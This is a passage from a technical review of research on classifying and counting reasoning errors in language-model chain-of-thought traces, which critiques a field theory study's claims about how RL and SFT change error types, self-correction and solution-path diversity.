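*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as knowledge, logical or formal, where formal errors break rules of arithmetic or syntax. It adds categories for overthinking and unsafe content, neither of which necessarily makes an answer wrong. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides errors more finely, into 8 groups and 23 types.

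The next table shows how each scheme labels individual mistakes. The first column of labels comes from Woodward and colleagues, and the others follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Mistake | Field theory study | Six arithmetic types | Planning or other | ReasoningLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2x-1)^2$ expanded wrongly | Mathematical | Calculation | Other | Formal |
| $\gamma^5$ squared to $-\mathbb{I}$ | Factual | None | Other | Knowledge |
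| $z^2$ derived, $z^{-2}$ concluded | Logical | None | Either | Logical |
| 1/4 derived, 1/3 in the code | Executional | Hallucination | Other | Logical |
| $y = A/x$ rearranged to $x = Ay$ | Mathematical or logical | Operator | Other | Formal |

The $z^{-2}$ mistake could count as either a planning or an execution error in the scheme used by Wang, Xu and colleagues, who list flawed logic under planning but instruct GPT-4o to classify errors at a specific step as execution errors. Their scheme also groups misremembered facts with bad algebra. Their finding that planning errors fell most under RL therefore does not directly contradict the field theory study, in which factual errors fell most.

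Severity scales also differ. In *Reasoning Jury*, an error is "fatal" if a model trained on the trace would learn a false general rule from it, and "major" if it is significant but local. The wrong value for $\gamma^5$ squared would be fatal on that scale and the bad expansion probably only major, although either could make the answer wrong.

### Finding where an error begins

An error's location also has to be defined. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied models that predict a program's output by working through its code. Three authors independently labelled the statement where the reasoning first went wrong and the reason the whole trace failed. Running the program shows what should happen at each statement, so the first error is fairly clear, but mathematics written in ordinary language has no such record to check against.

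*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first suspicious step may not be the source of the error. For example, a model might give an integral a plausible but incorrect limit and, several steps later, get a probability greater than 1. A checker that reads forward may accept the integral and mark the later step as the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues set $I_i = 1$ if the problem and the accepted earlier steps support step $i$. A forward checker marks the first step with $I_i = 0$ as the error. They add a second test, $O_i$, which is 1 if step $i$ provides a valid basis for step $i+1$. They prove that the $I$ values alone cannot always reveal steps with $I_i = 1$ and $O_i = 0$, which look fine given what came before but do not support what comes next. Their method then divides the suspicious passage into smaller units, checks it again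 and compares possible sources of the error across the trace.

The field theory pipeline's task is easier, at least when the model follows a route similar to the reference solution's, because that solution contains the correct limit.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count steps that inherit an earlier mistake. Wang, Singh and colleagues told their judges to flag every step built on an error and give it the same severity. Under that rule, an error that affects ten later steps counts as eleven faulty steps. A false alarm can also spread to later steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44% of the wrongly flagged steps were flagged as inheriting an error, and in the worst cases one wrongly flagged early statement led to a long run of these false flags.

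### How well models find errors

DeltaBench (He et al.) measures this on long traces. It contains 1,236 traces, averaging about 4,400 tokens, in which human annotators marked the faulty sections. The best judge in early 2025, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty sections that the judge flags). Scores fell as traces grew longer. Most judges were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors.

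Wang, Singh and colleagues tested models from 2025 and early 2026, mainly using a measure called balanced F1:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

Here $R$ is recall and $S$ is specificity, the share of sound steps that the judge does not flag. A judge that flagged half the steps at random would score about 50.

| Judge | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
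| gpt-oss-120B, one reading | up to 69.3 | 53.3–55.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, three readings and a debate | 82.3 | 61.5 |

By DeltaBench's original measure, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4, little better than GPT-4-turbo a year earlier.

The scores for a single reading by gpt-oss-120B are most relevant to the field theory study, which used the same model. They show how much one reading can miss, but they don't transfer directly, because these judges had neither a reference solution nor a cleaned trace. Combining three readings by the same model raised its score, mainly by finding more of the real errors, and precision hardly changed. Accepting only the steps that a majority of judges flagged lowered recall to between 38% and 63% across the panels tested, because judges seldom picked exactly the same steps.

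Good results on easier material are weak evidence that a model can check harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step-checking model, scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

Judges also miss some types of error more than others, which distorts a table of error types. Zhang and colleagues measured this by planting errors of known types in long traces that had passed a check for existing ones. Their best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a recall of 86% and a precision of 86% on formal errors. On logical errors its precision was 80%, but its recall was only 48%. The number of errors a judge reports is roughly

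$$N_{\text{reported}} \approx N_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

With those figures, 100 formal errors and 100 logical errors would appear in the table as about 100 and 60. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so nobody should use these ratios to correct another study's counts. They are still a good reason to distrust a claim that a model makes more algebra mistakes than logical ones. A claim that one type became rarer after training is more reliable, provided the judge is equally accurate on traces from before and after training.

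### Checks with a second analyser and with people

Woodward and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120B with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 52 wrong rollouts from seven problems. They varied which model cleaned the traces and which one classified the errors:

| Category | Claude cleans and classifies | gpt-oss cleans, Claude classifies | gpt-oss cleans and classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 70 | 83 | 80 |
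| Logical | 41 | 32 | 26 |
| Executional | 35 | 36 | 23 |
| Factual | 17 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 163 | 167 | 155 |

The totals are close, and mathematical errors are the most common type in every column. Woodward and colleagues consider this agreement good enough for aggregate statistics but call the results for individual problems noisy. They attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous categories. For example, many attempts misstated the propagator of a massive vector field, a standard formula that a model can either recall or derive. gpt-oss-120B consistently classified this as a factual error, while Claude classified some cases as logical errors and others as factual.

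The factual row calls for more caution than the totals suggest. Given the same cleaned traces, gpt-oss-120B reported 26 factual errors and Claude reported 16, and the study's main finding is based on this category. A constant bias would matter less in a before-and-after comparison, but all 52 rollouts came from the starting model, so the check cannot show whether the bias stays constant after training. The two models can also report similar totals while disagreeing about individual errors.

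There is less evidence from human readers. For *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person checked 180 responses in which a GPT model had reported faulty reasoning and agreed that all of them contained an error. The person's agreement with the model about the first wrong step is harder to interpret, because they saw the model's choice before looking for earlier mistakes. Misra and colleagues settled difficult cases by discussion and did not report how often their two readers had agreed beforehand. Low agreement would not necessarily mean that the readers were careless, since the physics experts found several labels defensible for the same mistake.

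### Depending on a reference solution

Woodward and colleagues consider a verified reference solution essential because it spares the analyser from solving each problem itself. VerifyBench tests how well models judge whether a final answer is correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites the VerifyBench creators' finding that withholding the reference answer lowered the judges' accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. Locating an error in a long derivation is a different task, but it probably benefits from a reference at least as much.

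A reference solution can also mislead the model judging an attempt. Wang, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for the point where an attempt diverged from the reference, and an unusual but valid method diverges early. Their fourth option, an acceptable answer, lets the judge avoid labelling such a method as an error. Woodward and colleagues instead have the analyser match equivalent operations, and they concede that it may overlook errors in very unusual solutions. If the reference is wrong, a correct attempt fails the automatic check and enters the analysis as an incorrect rollout, and the analyser may report errors that do not exist.

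### What cleaning throws away

Deleting abandoned branches solves the problem that made the first design fail, and much of what it removes is probably unimportant. DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the sections in its traces redundant and about 68% of the models' reflections useless. But nearly a third of the reflections helped, and a reader cannot always tell which ones.

The model still has the abandoned text in its input when it writes the answer, but the analyser does not. Suppose the model makes an algebra mistake in one approach, abandons that approach, and later reuses the resulting value. After cleaning, the value has no visible source. The analyser might record a logical error for an unjustified assumption, although the mistake was mathematical and is no longer in the text. An abandoned approach could also affect the answer even if the model reuses no value from it, for instance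 by turning the model away from a method that would have worked.

The first two columns of Woodward and colleagues' check with Claude give some idea of how cleaning affects the error counts, though the researchers did not compare different cleaning instructions. Claude classified the errors in both columns, but when gpt-oss-120B cleaned the traces instead of Claude, mathematical errors rose from 70 to 83 and logical errors fell from 41 to 32. Some of that difference may be chance variation between runs.

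A direct test would be to give the model its own cleaned trace and have it continue to an answer many times. If it usually reached the same wrong answer, the deleted text probably had little to do with the failure. If the answers changed, the cause may have been in the deleted text, which the analyser never received.

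## Reading the shift in error types

Woodward and colleagues ran this pipeline on the failures from the 20 problems that each method improved most. RL cut failures on its 20 problems from 1,378 to 480, and SFT cut failures on its 20 from 1,499 to 493. Ten problems appear in both sets, which allows a direct comparison. The totals below are the error frequencies multiplied by the number of failures.

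| Ten shared problems | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Factual errors per failure | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Mathematical errors per failure | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Factual errors, total | about 397 | about 67 | about 68 |
| Mathematical errors, total | about 360 | about 154 | about 128 |

Mathematical errors fell by 57% under RL and 64% under SFT, but the number of failures fell more, by 67% and 70%, so mathematical errors per failure rose. That rise doesn't show that training made the model worse at algebra. Factual errors fell by 83% under both methods, and the total numbers of logical and executional errors also fell.

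The two methods had almost the same effect on these ten problems. Woodward and colleagues contrast this with the conventional view that SFT teaches knowledge while RL improves reasoning and strategy. They conclude that both methods worked mainly by improving the model's knowledge of physics facts, and that this is probably true of training on a single field in general.

The close match between RL and SFT holds for the ten problems that both improved most, but may not hold elsewhere. On SFT's full set of 20 problems, factual errors fell only from 0.51 to 0.44 per failure, compared with a fall from 0.59 to 0.37 on RL's 20. Subtracting the shared problems leaves ten in each set. Factual errors rose slightly on SFT's ten, from about 0.47 to 0.53 per failure, and fell on RL's ten, from about 0.63 to 0.46.

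"Factual" is also a broad label that includes misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result. Other findings in the study suggest that missing knowledge was not the model's main obstacle. On the easy set, the starting model solved problems on postgraduate topics 48.7% of the time, but those on advanced undergraduate topics only 33.0% of the time. The reference solutions for the postgraduate problems were shorter, averaging 2,342 characters against 3,003. Woodward and colleagues infer that the number of steps matters more than the depth of physics required. A longer derivation gives a model more chances to misread or contradict itself, so length may also have caused some of the factual errors.

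RL probably reduced factual errors by making correct recall more reliable, because it reinforces only what the model already produces on some attempts. A smaller experiment by Woodward and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a model with RL on 35 problems about fermions and spinors, then tested it on 65 easier problems on the same topic. Its mean@5 rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, but its pass@5 stayed at 54.5%, so the model had become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems. On nine harder problems, pass@5 rose from 22.2% to 55.6%, but nine problems are too few to support much of a conclusion.

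### How the mix can change when no skill does

Each of these frequencies pools the failures from several problems. Training may almost solve one problem and barely help with another, so that most of the remaining failures come from the second. If the model tends to make a different type of error on the second problem, the pooled frequencies change even if the mix of error types on each problem stays the same.

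Here is an invented example with two problems and 100 attempts at each:

| | Failures before | Failures after | Factual errors per failure | Mathematical errors per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 80 | 10 | 0.8 before and after | 0.2 before and after |
| Problem B | 80 | 60 | 0.2 before and after | 0.8 before and after |
| Pooled | 160 | 70 | 0.50 before, 0.29 after | 0.50 before, 0.71 after |

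On each problem, training removed the same share of factual errors as of mathematical errors. But when the problems are pooled, factual errors per failure fall sharply and mathematical errors per failure rise, much as in the field theory results.

Comparing totals does not remove this difficulty. In the example, factual errors fall from 80 to 20 and mathematical errors only from 80 to 50, because training nearly solved the problem with more factual errors. The totals show that training did not increase algebra mistakes, but they can't show that it corrects factual errors more readily than mathematical ones.

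The remedy is to measure the error frequency separately for each problem, then combine the results using the same weights before and after training. If $W_p$ is the number of failures on problem $p$ before training, $W$ is their sum, and $f'_{c,p}$ is the frequency of error type $c$ on that problem after training, the reweighted frequency is

$$f'_{c,\text{reweighted}} = \sum_p \frac{W_p}{W}\, f'_{c,p}$$

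In the example, each problem has a weight of one half, so the reweighted frequency of factual errors is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, the same as before training. If the field theory results still showed a fall after the same calculation, that would be much better evidence that training changed the kind of mistake the model makes.

Reweighting works poorly for problems that the trained model almost always solves. Two or three failures give a very noisy frequency, and a problem with no failures has none. An analyst can sample more attempts at these problems or exclude them from both sides of the comparison, but excluding them discards the cases in which training worked best.

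Woodward and colleagues recognise that the remaining failures come from harder problems and call the result a "compositional shift", but they still treat the fall in factual errors as the main way training helped. The pooled frequencies fit that explanation, but they also fit the one in the invented example.

There is good evidence that RL concentrates failures on hard problems. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park et al., 2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Instruct models and compared their success rates before and after training on each problem in MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems, using 64 attempts per problem. Success rates rose most, by about 35 percentage points, on test problems that the model had already solved about 60% of the time. Gains were much smaller on harder problems, and the trained model solved no test problem that it could not solve before.

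Even on a single problem, dividing the number of errors by the number of failures can mislead. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of containing a factual error and, independently, a 30% chance of containing a mathematical one, and that either makes the answer wrong. Then 65% of attempts fail, with 0.46 mathematical errors per failure. If training reduces the chance of a factual error to 10% and the chance of a mathematical error stays at 30%, 37% of attempts fail, but mathematical errors rise to 0.81 per failure.

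Dividing by the number of attempts avoids this, because the chance of a mathematical error is 30% per attempt both before and after. On the shared field theory problems, mathematical errors in failed rollouts fell from 36 per 100 attempts to 15 after RL and 13 after SFT.

### The effect of choosing the most improved problems

The measured improvement on each problem is partly real and partly luck. Choosing the problems that improved most therefore favours those on which the starting model happened to do badly or the trained model happened to do well. A fresh set of attempts at these problems would usually show smaller gains, an effect known as regression to the mean.

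Luck probably explains little of the gain in this study. Accuracy on RL's 20 problems rose by 45 percentage points, from 31% to 76%. With 100 attempts by each model, the standard error of the improvement on one problem is about 6 points. If the researchers had ranked problems using five attempts by each model, the standard error would have been about 28 points, and luck could have determined much of the ranking.

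A more serious concern is that the ranking leaves out most of the failures. The scores on all 80 easy problems imply that the RL model failed about 3,670 times in 8,000 attempts, down from about 4,850. Roughly three quarters of that fall came from the 20 problems in the analysis. On the other 60, failures fell by only about 8%, and these problems account for 87% of the RL model's remaining failures and 85% of the SFT model's. Woodward and colleagues suggest that algebra is now the main obstacle, but their figures for the shared problems cover only 240 of the RL model's roughly 3,670 failures.

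Choosing the problems with the largest gains may also exaggerate the drop in one type of error. If a problem depends on one formula, learning to recall that formula could raise accuracy from 20% to 80% and put the problem near the top of the list. More careful algebra might add a few points to dozens of problems and put none of them in the top 20. Factual errors could then appear to fall most even if training reduced both types equally across the whole set.

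The overlap between the two sets needs similar caution. They share ten problems, while chance alone would give about five, and Woodward and colleagues take this as evidence that RL and SFT improve performance on similar problems. The correlation of 0.43 between the two methods' gains also supports this reading. But both gains are measured from the same starting score, so bad luck in the starting model's attempts makes both look larger. A problem that the starting model already solved 95% of the time also had almost no room to improve under either method.

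To remove the effect of luck, researchers can choose problems using half of the attempts and measure errors in the other half. The selection of problems would still be narrow. A random sample of ten failures per problem from each of the three models would cover the whole easy set with at most 2,400 rollouts, fewer than the roughly 3,100 in the original analysis.

### Does RL mainly improve facts, planning or execution?

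The hierarchical reasoning study by Wang, Xu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about RL. In every model whose errors they tracked, planning errors fell more than other errors. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall. They suggest that this model may have become better at carrying out steps, but that its plans were still too poor for this to produce correct answers.

The classification method allows another explanation. Because each failure received only one label, an attempt with a bad plan and an arithmetic slip would usually count as a planning error. If RL corrected the plan but not the slip, the attempt would move into the other category. Planning errors would then fall and other errors would rise, even if the model's arithmetic had not changed.

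The field theory study has no category for planning, and its nearest equivalent is logical errors. On SFT's 20 problems, the number of logical errors fell by about 65% and the other three types together fell by about 63%, so there is no sign here that planning improved most. Logical errors are a weak substitute for planning errors, though, because an analyser could record a bad plan as a wrong fact or an unjustified assumption. Classifying the same traces under both schemes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

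Different labels explain less of the conflict with Qin and colleagues, who also separated planning from execution in mathematics and found that GRPO mainly improved execution. They listed the essential steps in each reference solution and used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether an attempt contained all of them and, if so, whether it carried them out correctly. The planning score covers all attempts, but the execution score covers only those with a sound plan. Slips in attempts with bad plans are therefore left out of the execution score and cannot distort it when planning improves.

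Differences between the benchmarks probably account for much of this disagreement. Most MATH-500 problems have one natural approach with three or four steps, and even a 0.5-billion-parameter model usually found it, so RL had few planning errors to remove. The benchmarks Wang, Xu and colleagues used include AIME and olympiad problems, where finding an approach is harder. Qin and colleagues also expect planning to matter more on advanced competition problems. This explanation is untested because neither group applied its method to the other's traces.

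Qin and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the field theory study. GRPO reduced basic errors of logic and elementary mathematical errors, such as saying that a triangle has six sides, but it did not meaningfully reduce mistakes about high-school mathematics. They conclude that RL made the model steadier without teaching it new mathematics. The field theory results could still fit this conclusion if the starting model already knew the relevant formulas but recalled them unreliably. But nobody has shown that it didn't also know the high-school mathematics and recall it unreliably.

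In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison outside physics of error types under RL and SFT. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names, including one that removes repeated neighbouring letters and one that puts quotation marks around every letter. They then used RL to train one copy of the model to apply one function to the output of another, and trained a second copy on the same task using SFT on correct worked solutions. A third copy received RL on single functions only.

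The test problems nested three functions, and Gemini-2.5-Pro classified the responses. After SFT, the model's main error was ignoring the nesting, and most of its other errors came from misunderstanding it. RL on single functions left almost the same pattern. After RL on nested functions, the model never ignored the nesting. It solved 28.1% of the problems, and its main error, at 55%, was getting an individual function wrong.

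RL and SFT therefore produced very different error profiles here, unlike in the field theory study. But SFT also failed to improve accuracy, which never rose above 2.6% on these problems, so there was little reason to expect its errors to change. In the field theory study, both methods removed about two thirds of the failures, which may partly explain their similar error profiles. The third copy also shows that RL produced this shift in errors only when the training problems required nesting.

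The increase in single-function errors also needs careful interpretation, because it does not mean that the model became worse at individual functions. Yuan and colleagues counted these errors only when a response had handled the nesting correctly. Models that ignored the nesting may have been just as bad at individual functions, but the classification would not have shown this. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) may still be right to take a shift towards errors on basic tasks as a sign that RL helps a model organise its reasoning.

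The starting model can matter just as much. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to answer questions about invented people. Some facts were in the prompt, and the model had to remember others from training. For instance, to find the occupation of an editor's business partner, it might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner and occupation. One starting model had learned through SFT to use the two sources separately, while another had learned from examples that combined them. Both then received RL on questions that combined the two sources.

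Cheng and colleagues examined questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after RL, and recorded the first wrong step. This limits the composition problem, because both sets of errors come from the same questions.

| Earlier SFT | First error in using the prompt | First error in recalling a fact | Average position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills, before RL | 86% | 14% | 18.5% of the way through |
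| Separate skills, after RL | 30% | 70% | 71.8% |
| Combined examples, before RL | 90% | 10% | 54.5% |
| Combined examples, after RL | 86% | 14% | 45.0% |

After SFT on separate skills, most of the errors that remained after RL were memory errors, the opposite of what the field theory study found. The model got much further before its first mistake, often to a final step that depended on memory, so it had not necessarily become worse at remembering facts. With the other starting model, RL changed the pattern very little. If an RL study had used only one of these models, its conclusion about what RL corrects would have depended heavily on which one.

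Other work confirms that the training problems and the earlier SFT matter, but does not settle exactly how. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on separate skills did not reliably help with problems that combined them, whereas RL on combined problems usually helped with both the combinations and the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found strong gains on isolated mathematical skills but little improvement in combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve longer chains of problems only if its earlier SFT had included some short chains. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it.

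A plausible reading of these results is that RL helps most with whatever most often prevents the model from succeeding, provided the model sometimes gets past it. The obstacle could be planning on an olympiad problem, arithmetic on a high-school problem or an unreliable formula in physics. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests that the outcome depends on which skills a model already has and which weakness stops it from combining them. Testing this directly would require applying one set of error labels to several starting models on both easy and hard problems. The field theory study is unusual in comparing error types after RL and SFT when both had worked well, but it covers only one starting model and one run of each method.

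### Open models and the gap between text and computation

Woodward and colleagues argue that faithfulness is less of a concern in their study because they used an open model. Companies that sell access to closed models may hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary, which could omit an error or silently correct it. With an open model, researchers can save every token and know that no provider has altered the text.

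This solves the problem of missing text, but it does not show that the model used the text in the way the words suggest. Valmeekam and colleagues had complete access to the maze models discussed earlier and still found that RL increased the share of correct solutions that came with invalid traces.

Woodward and colleagues accept that a visible trace need not match the model's internal computation, and they recommend treating their results as trends in the generated text. That is reasonable for the error counts, but they go further when they claim that better factual grounding was the main reason the model produced more correct answers. The trained models might write down the right formula more often partly because they have learned a more careful style, and some other change might account for part of the gain in accuracy.

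Open models also allow researchers to correct a step and let the model continue from it, which the study did not do. In the failure where the model wrote that $\gamma^5$ squares to $-\mathbb{I}$, they could change the sign and sample 100 continuations from that point, then sample another 100 with the error left in place. If the corrected version reached the right answer far more often, the written mistake would have helped cause the failure. Repeating this for factual and mathematical errors would show which type prevents more correct answers.

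## Changes in length, self-correction and solution paths

RL and SFT left similar mixes of errors on the ten field theory problems where both helped most, but they changed the form of the traces differently. Woodward and colleagues compared trace length and backtracking in 8,000 traces per model, 100 for each of the 80 easy problems. They used 13 text patterns to count backtracking, defined as explicit self-correction such as "Wait, no" or "I made a mistake". They left out words like "Hmm" and "Actually", which don't necessarily signal a reversal.

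| Average per trace | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all attempts | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Tokens, correct attempts | 3,594 | 5,399 | about 5,400 |
| Tokens, incorrect attempts | 9,406 | about 9,200 | 12,477 |
| Backtracks, all attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracks, correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks, incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

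The two figures marked "about" follow from the published averages and accuracies. RL barely changed the overall averages, but successful attempts became longer and contained more self-correction. SFT made traces longer and reduced backtracking in both successful and failed attempts. The starting model and the RL model backtracked about 3.4 times per 1,000 tokens, and the SFT model about 1.7 times.

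Woodward and colleagues think the SFT model copied its teacher's verbosity rather than reasoning more deeply. This fits the successful attempts, which are close in length to the teacher's average of about 5,200 tokens. It explains the very long failures less well, because the model was trained only on traces that ended in right answers. Excluding the teacher's failed traces may also have reduced backtracking. The starting model corrected itself less than half as often in successful attempts as in failed ones. If the same was true of the teacher, the training examples contained unusually little self-correction.

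Some of the drop could also come from the counting method. Woodward and colleagues checked their patterns by reading more than 400 traces from "both models", but the comparison includes three models. If the SFT model learned its teacher's self-correction phrases, the patterns could miss some of them.

### Did RL redirect self-correction?

Woodward and colleagues conclude that RL moved backtracking towards problems the model can solve and away from futile loops. But after training, the correct attempts also include more attempts at hard problems, which may need more corrections whichever model solves them. The error counts have the same composition problem.

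The published averages allow a rough test. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 54.1%. Suppose that the 39.4% of attempts that would have succeeded anyway still averaged 12.9 backtracks. The newly correct attempts, 14.7% of the total, would then need an average of

$$\frac{54.1 \times 20.6 - 39.4 \times 12.9}{54.1 - 39.4} \approx 41$$

That is well above the average of 31.4 backtracks in the starting model's failures. Such a high average would be surprising, since training probably turns the easier failures into successes first. So harder problems alone probably don't explain the rise, but they could explain a lot of it. If the newly correct attempts had averaged 31.4 backtracks, the average for all correct attempts would have risen from 12.9 to 17.9, about two thirds of the rise to 20.6.

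The fall in average backtracks per failed attempt, from 31.4 to 27.7, adds little evidence because the composition account also predicts it. Removing attempts with 41 backtracks each from the failures would leave an average of about 28.

For SFT, however, the newly correct attempts would need to average roughly 9,000 tokens by the same calculation, slightly less than the starting model's failures. Harder problems could therefore explain nearly all of the extra length in SFT's correct attempts, but they cannot explain why backtracking fell, since they should have increased it.

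These calculations use averages, but data for each problem would settle the question. Researchers could average the backtracks in the RL-trained model's correct attempts at each problem, then weight each problem by how often the starting model solved it. A result near 12.9 would mean that only the mix of problems had changed, while one near 20 would mean that RL had made the model correct itself more on problems it could already solve.

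A larger study shows how much controlling for the problem can matter. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, then used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million traces. For their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with such a change and 16.4% in the rest. But more than 80% of the changes occurred in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. On mathematics alone, the gap was 18 percentage points, and controlling for the problem reduced it to about 8.

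Changes of strategy did not become more common or more useful during training. This is evidence against the idea that RL teaches productive self-correction. However, RL raised this model's mathematics accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so there was little improvement for self-correction to explain.

### Why the word "wait" is weak evidence of checking

Counts of self-correction often depend on very few words. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's outputs for 17 words and phrases, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". "Wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the matches. The field theory patterns are stricter, but they too detect only words that announce a correction.

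"Wait" is also more common in incorrect reasoning traces. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured how likely a model was to begin a new paragraph with the word. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the field theory model, the probability averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones.

Hwang and colleagues also stopped traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer, which tended to jump suddenly in successful traces. A "wait" before the jump usually reopened or extended the reasoning, while one after it usually rechecked a decision already made. Counting how often "wait" appears does not distinguish these two uses. A model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 traces also used "wait", but its uses corresponded less closely to confident changes of answer. SFT can therefore teach the word more readily than the behaviour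 associated with it.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often reasoning models change their answers. They collected 3,427 rollouts on mathematics problems from each of eight models and used gpt-oss-120B to find each point where a model reached a possible final answer. People judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct. More than 90% of the reflections after the first answer kept the same answer or moved between equally correct forms of it, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

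This doesn't mean that all backtracking is useless, because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a complete answer. They would have missed a sign corrected halfway through a derivation. Checking can also help when the model is prompted to do it. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for a second attempt, with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and changed about 23,500 right ones to wrong.

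*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best number of backtracks in the SFT examples used before RL depended on the task: zero for simple grid puzzles, one for an arithmetic game and at least five for Sudoku. Without such examples, RL produced traces with no backtracking on most of the tasks tested.

A better measure would track how the answer changes within each trace. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports how many traces with a wrong intermediate answer end with the right one. Applying this measure to the field theory traces, and also counting the right answers that the model later abandoned, would show whether the extra 7.7 backtracks in RL's correct attempts repaired anything. Even then, a written check may have no effect on the answer, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues found for some self-verification steps in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025).

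### Counting distinct solution paths

Backtracking describes what happens within one trace. Matsutani and colleagues asked how much a model's attempts at the same problem differ from one another. Among the 256 attempts at each problem, they compared every pair of correct ones and every pair of incorrect ones using chrF, a measure of shared character sequences:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

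Here $P$ is the share of the first text's sequences that also occur in the second, $R$ is the share of the second's that occur in the first, and $\beta$ is 2, which gives $R$ more weight. They then grouped similar traces, with a similarity threshold of 60 out of 100, and counted each group as one path. These are the average numbers of paths per problem on AIME 2024:

| Model size and outcome | Base | RL | SFT | SFT, then RL |
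|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| 1.5B, incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| 7B, correct | 7.3 | 3.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| 7B, incorrect | 82.5 | 27.2 | 38.8 | 14.6 |
| 14B, correct | 7.5 | 1.9 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| 14B, incorrect | 157.5 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 17.8 |

According to Matsutani and colleagues, SFT adds correct paths and RL removes incorrect ones, and they think this is why SFT followed by RL works well. The field theory study started its RL run from the 7B SFT model, so the last step in the 7B rows is the closest parallel to that run.

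Part of the pattern follows from accuracy alone. A model that solves a problem in 10 of 256 attempts can have at most 10 correct paths, while one that solves it in 150 can have up to 150. Higher accuracy also leaves fewer failures to group. The paper describes no adjustment for this. The most convincing result is therefore that RL reduced the number of correct paths relative to the base model at all three sizes, since higher accuracy would tend to increase that number. This narrowing could also explain why a base model can overtake its RL-trained version in pass@k when both get many attempts.

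SFT's effect depends more on the data. When Matsutani and colleagues trained the 1.5B base model on a small set with one solution per problem, the number of correct paths rose from 4.4 to 6.9, while the number of incorrect paths rose from 88.2 to 188.9. In the 14B model, SFT reduced the number of correct paths on AMC 2023, an easier competition, from 32.8 to 24.1.

Different paths can use the same mathematical method, because chrF compares only the words of two traces. Lowering the similarity threshold from 60 to 50 cut the 7B SFT model's correct paths on AIME 2024 from 39.1 to 5.6. It still had more than the base model (3.3) or the RL model (1.4), but the original 39.1 paths were not necessarily 39 different ways to solve a problem.

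### Graphs of reasoning steps

Matsutani and colleagues also examined individual sentences. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the sentences from all four models into 2,000 groups. Each group became a node in a graph, and each trace became a route from node to node. They then ranked the nodes by how often a model visited them and fitted an exponential curve:

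$$\log_{10} X(R) = \alpha - \beta R$$

$X(R)$ is the visit frequency of the node at rank $R$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in chrF) is the decay rate. A high $\beta$ means that a few kinds of step dominate. In one example, $\beta$ was 0.042 for the 1.5B base model and 0.086 after RL, so visits fell tenfold every 24 places in the ranking before RL and every 12 places after it.

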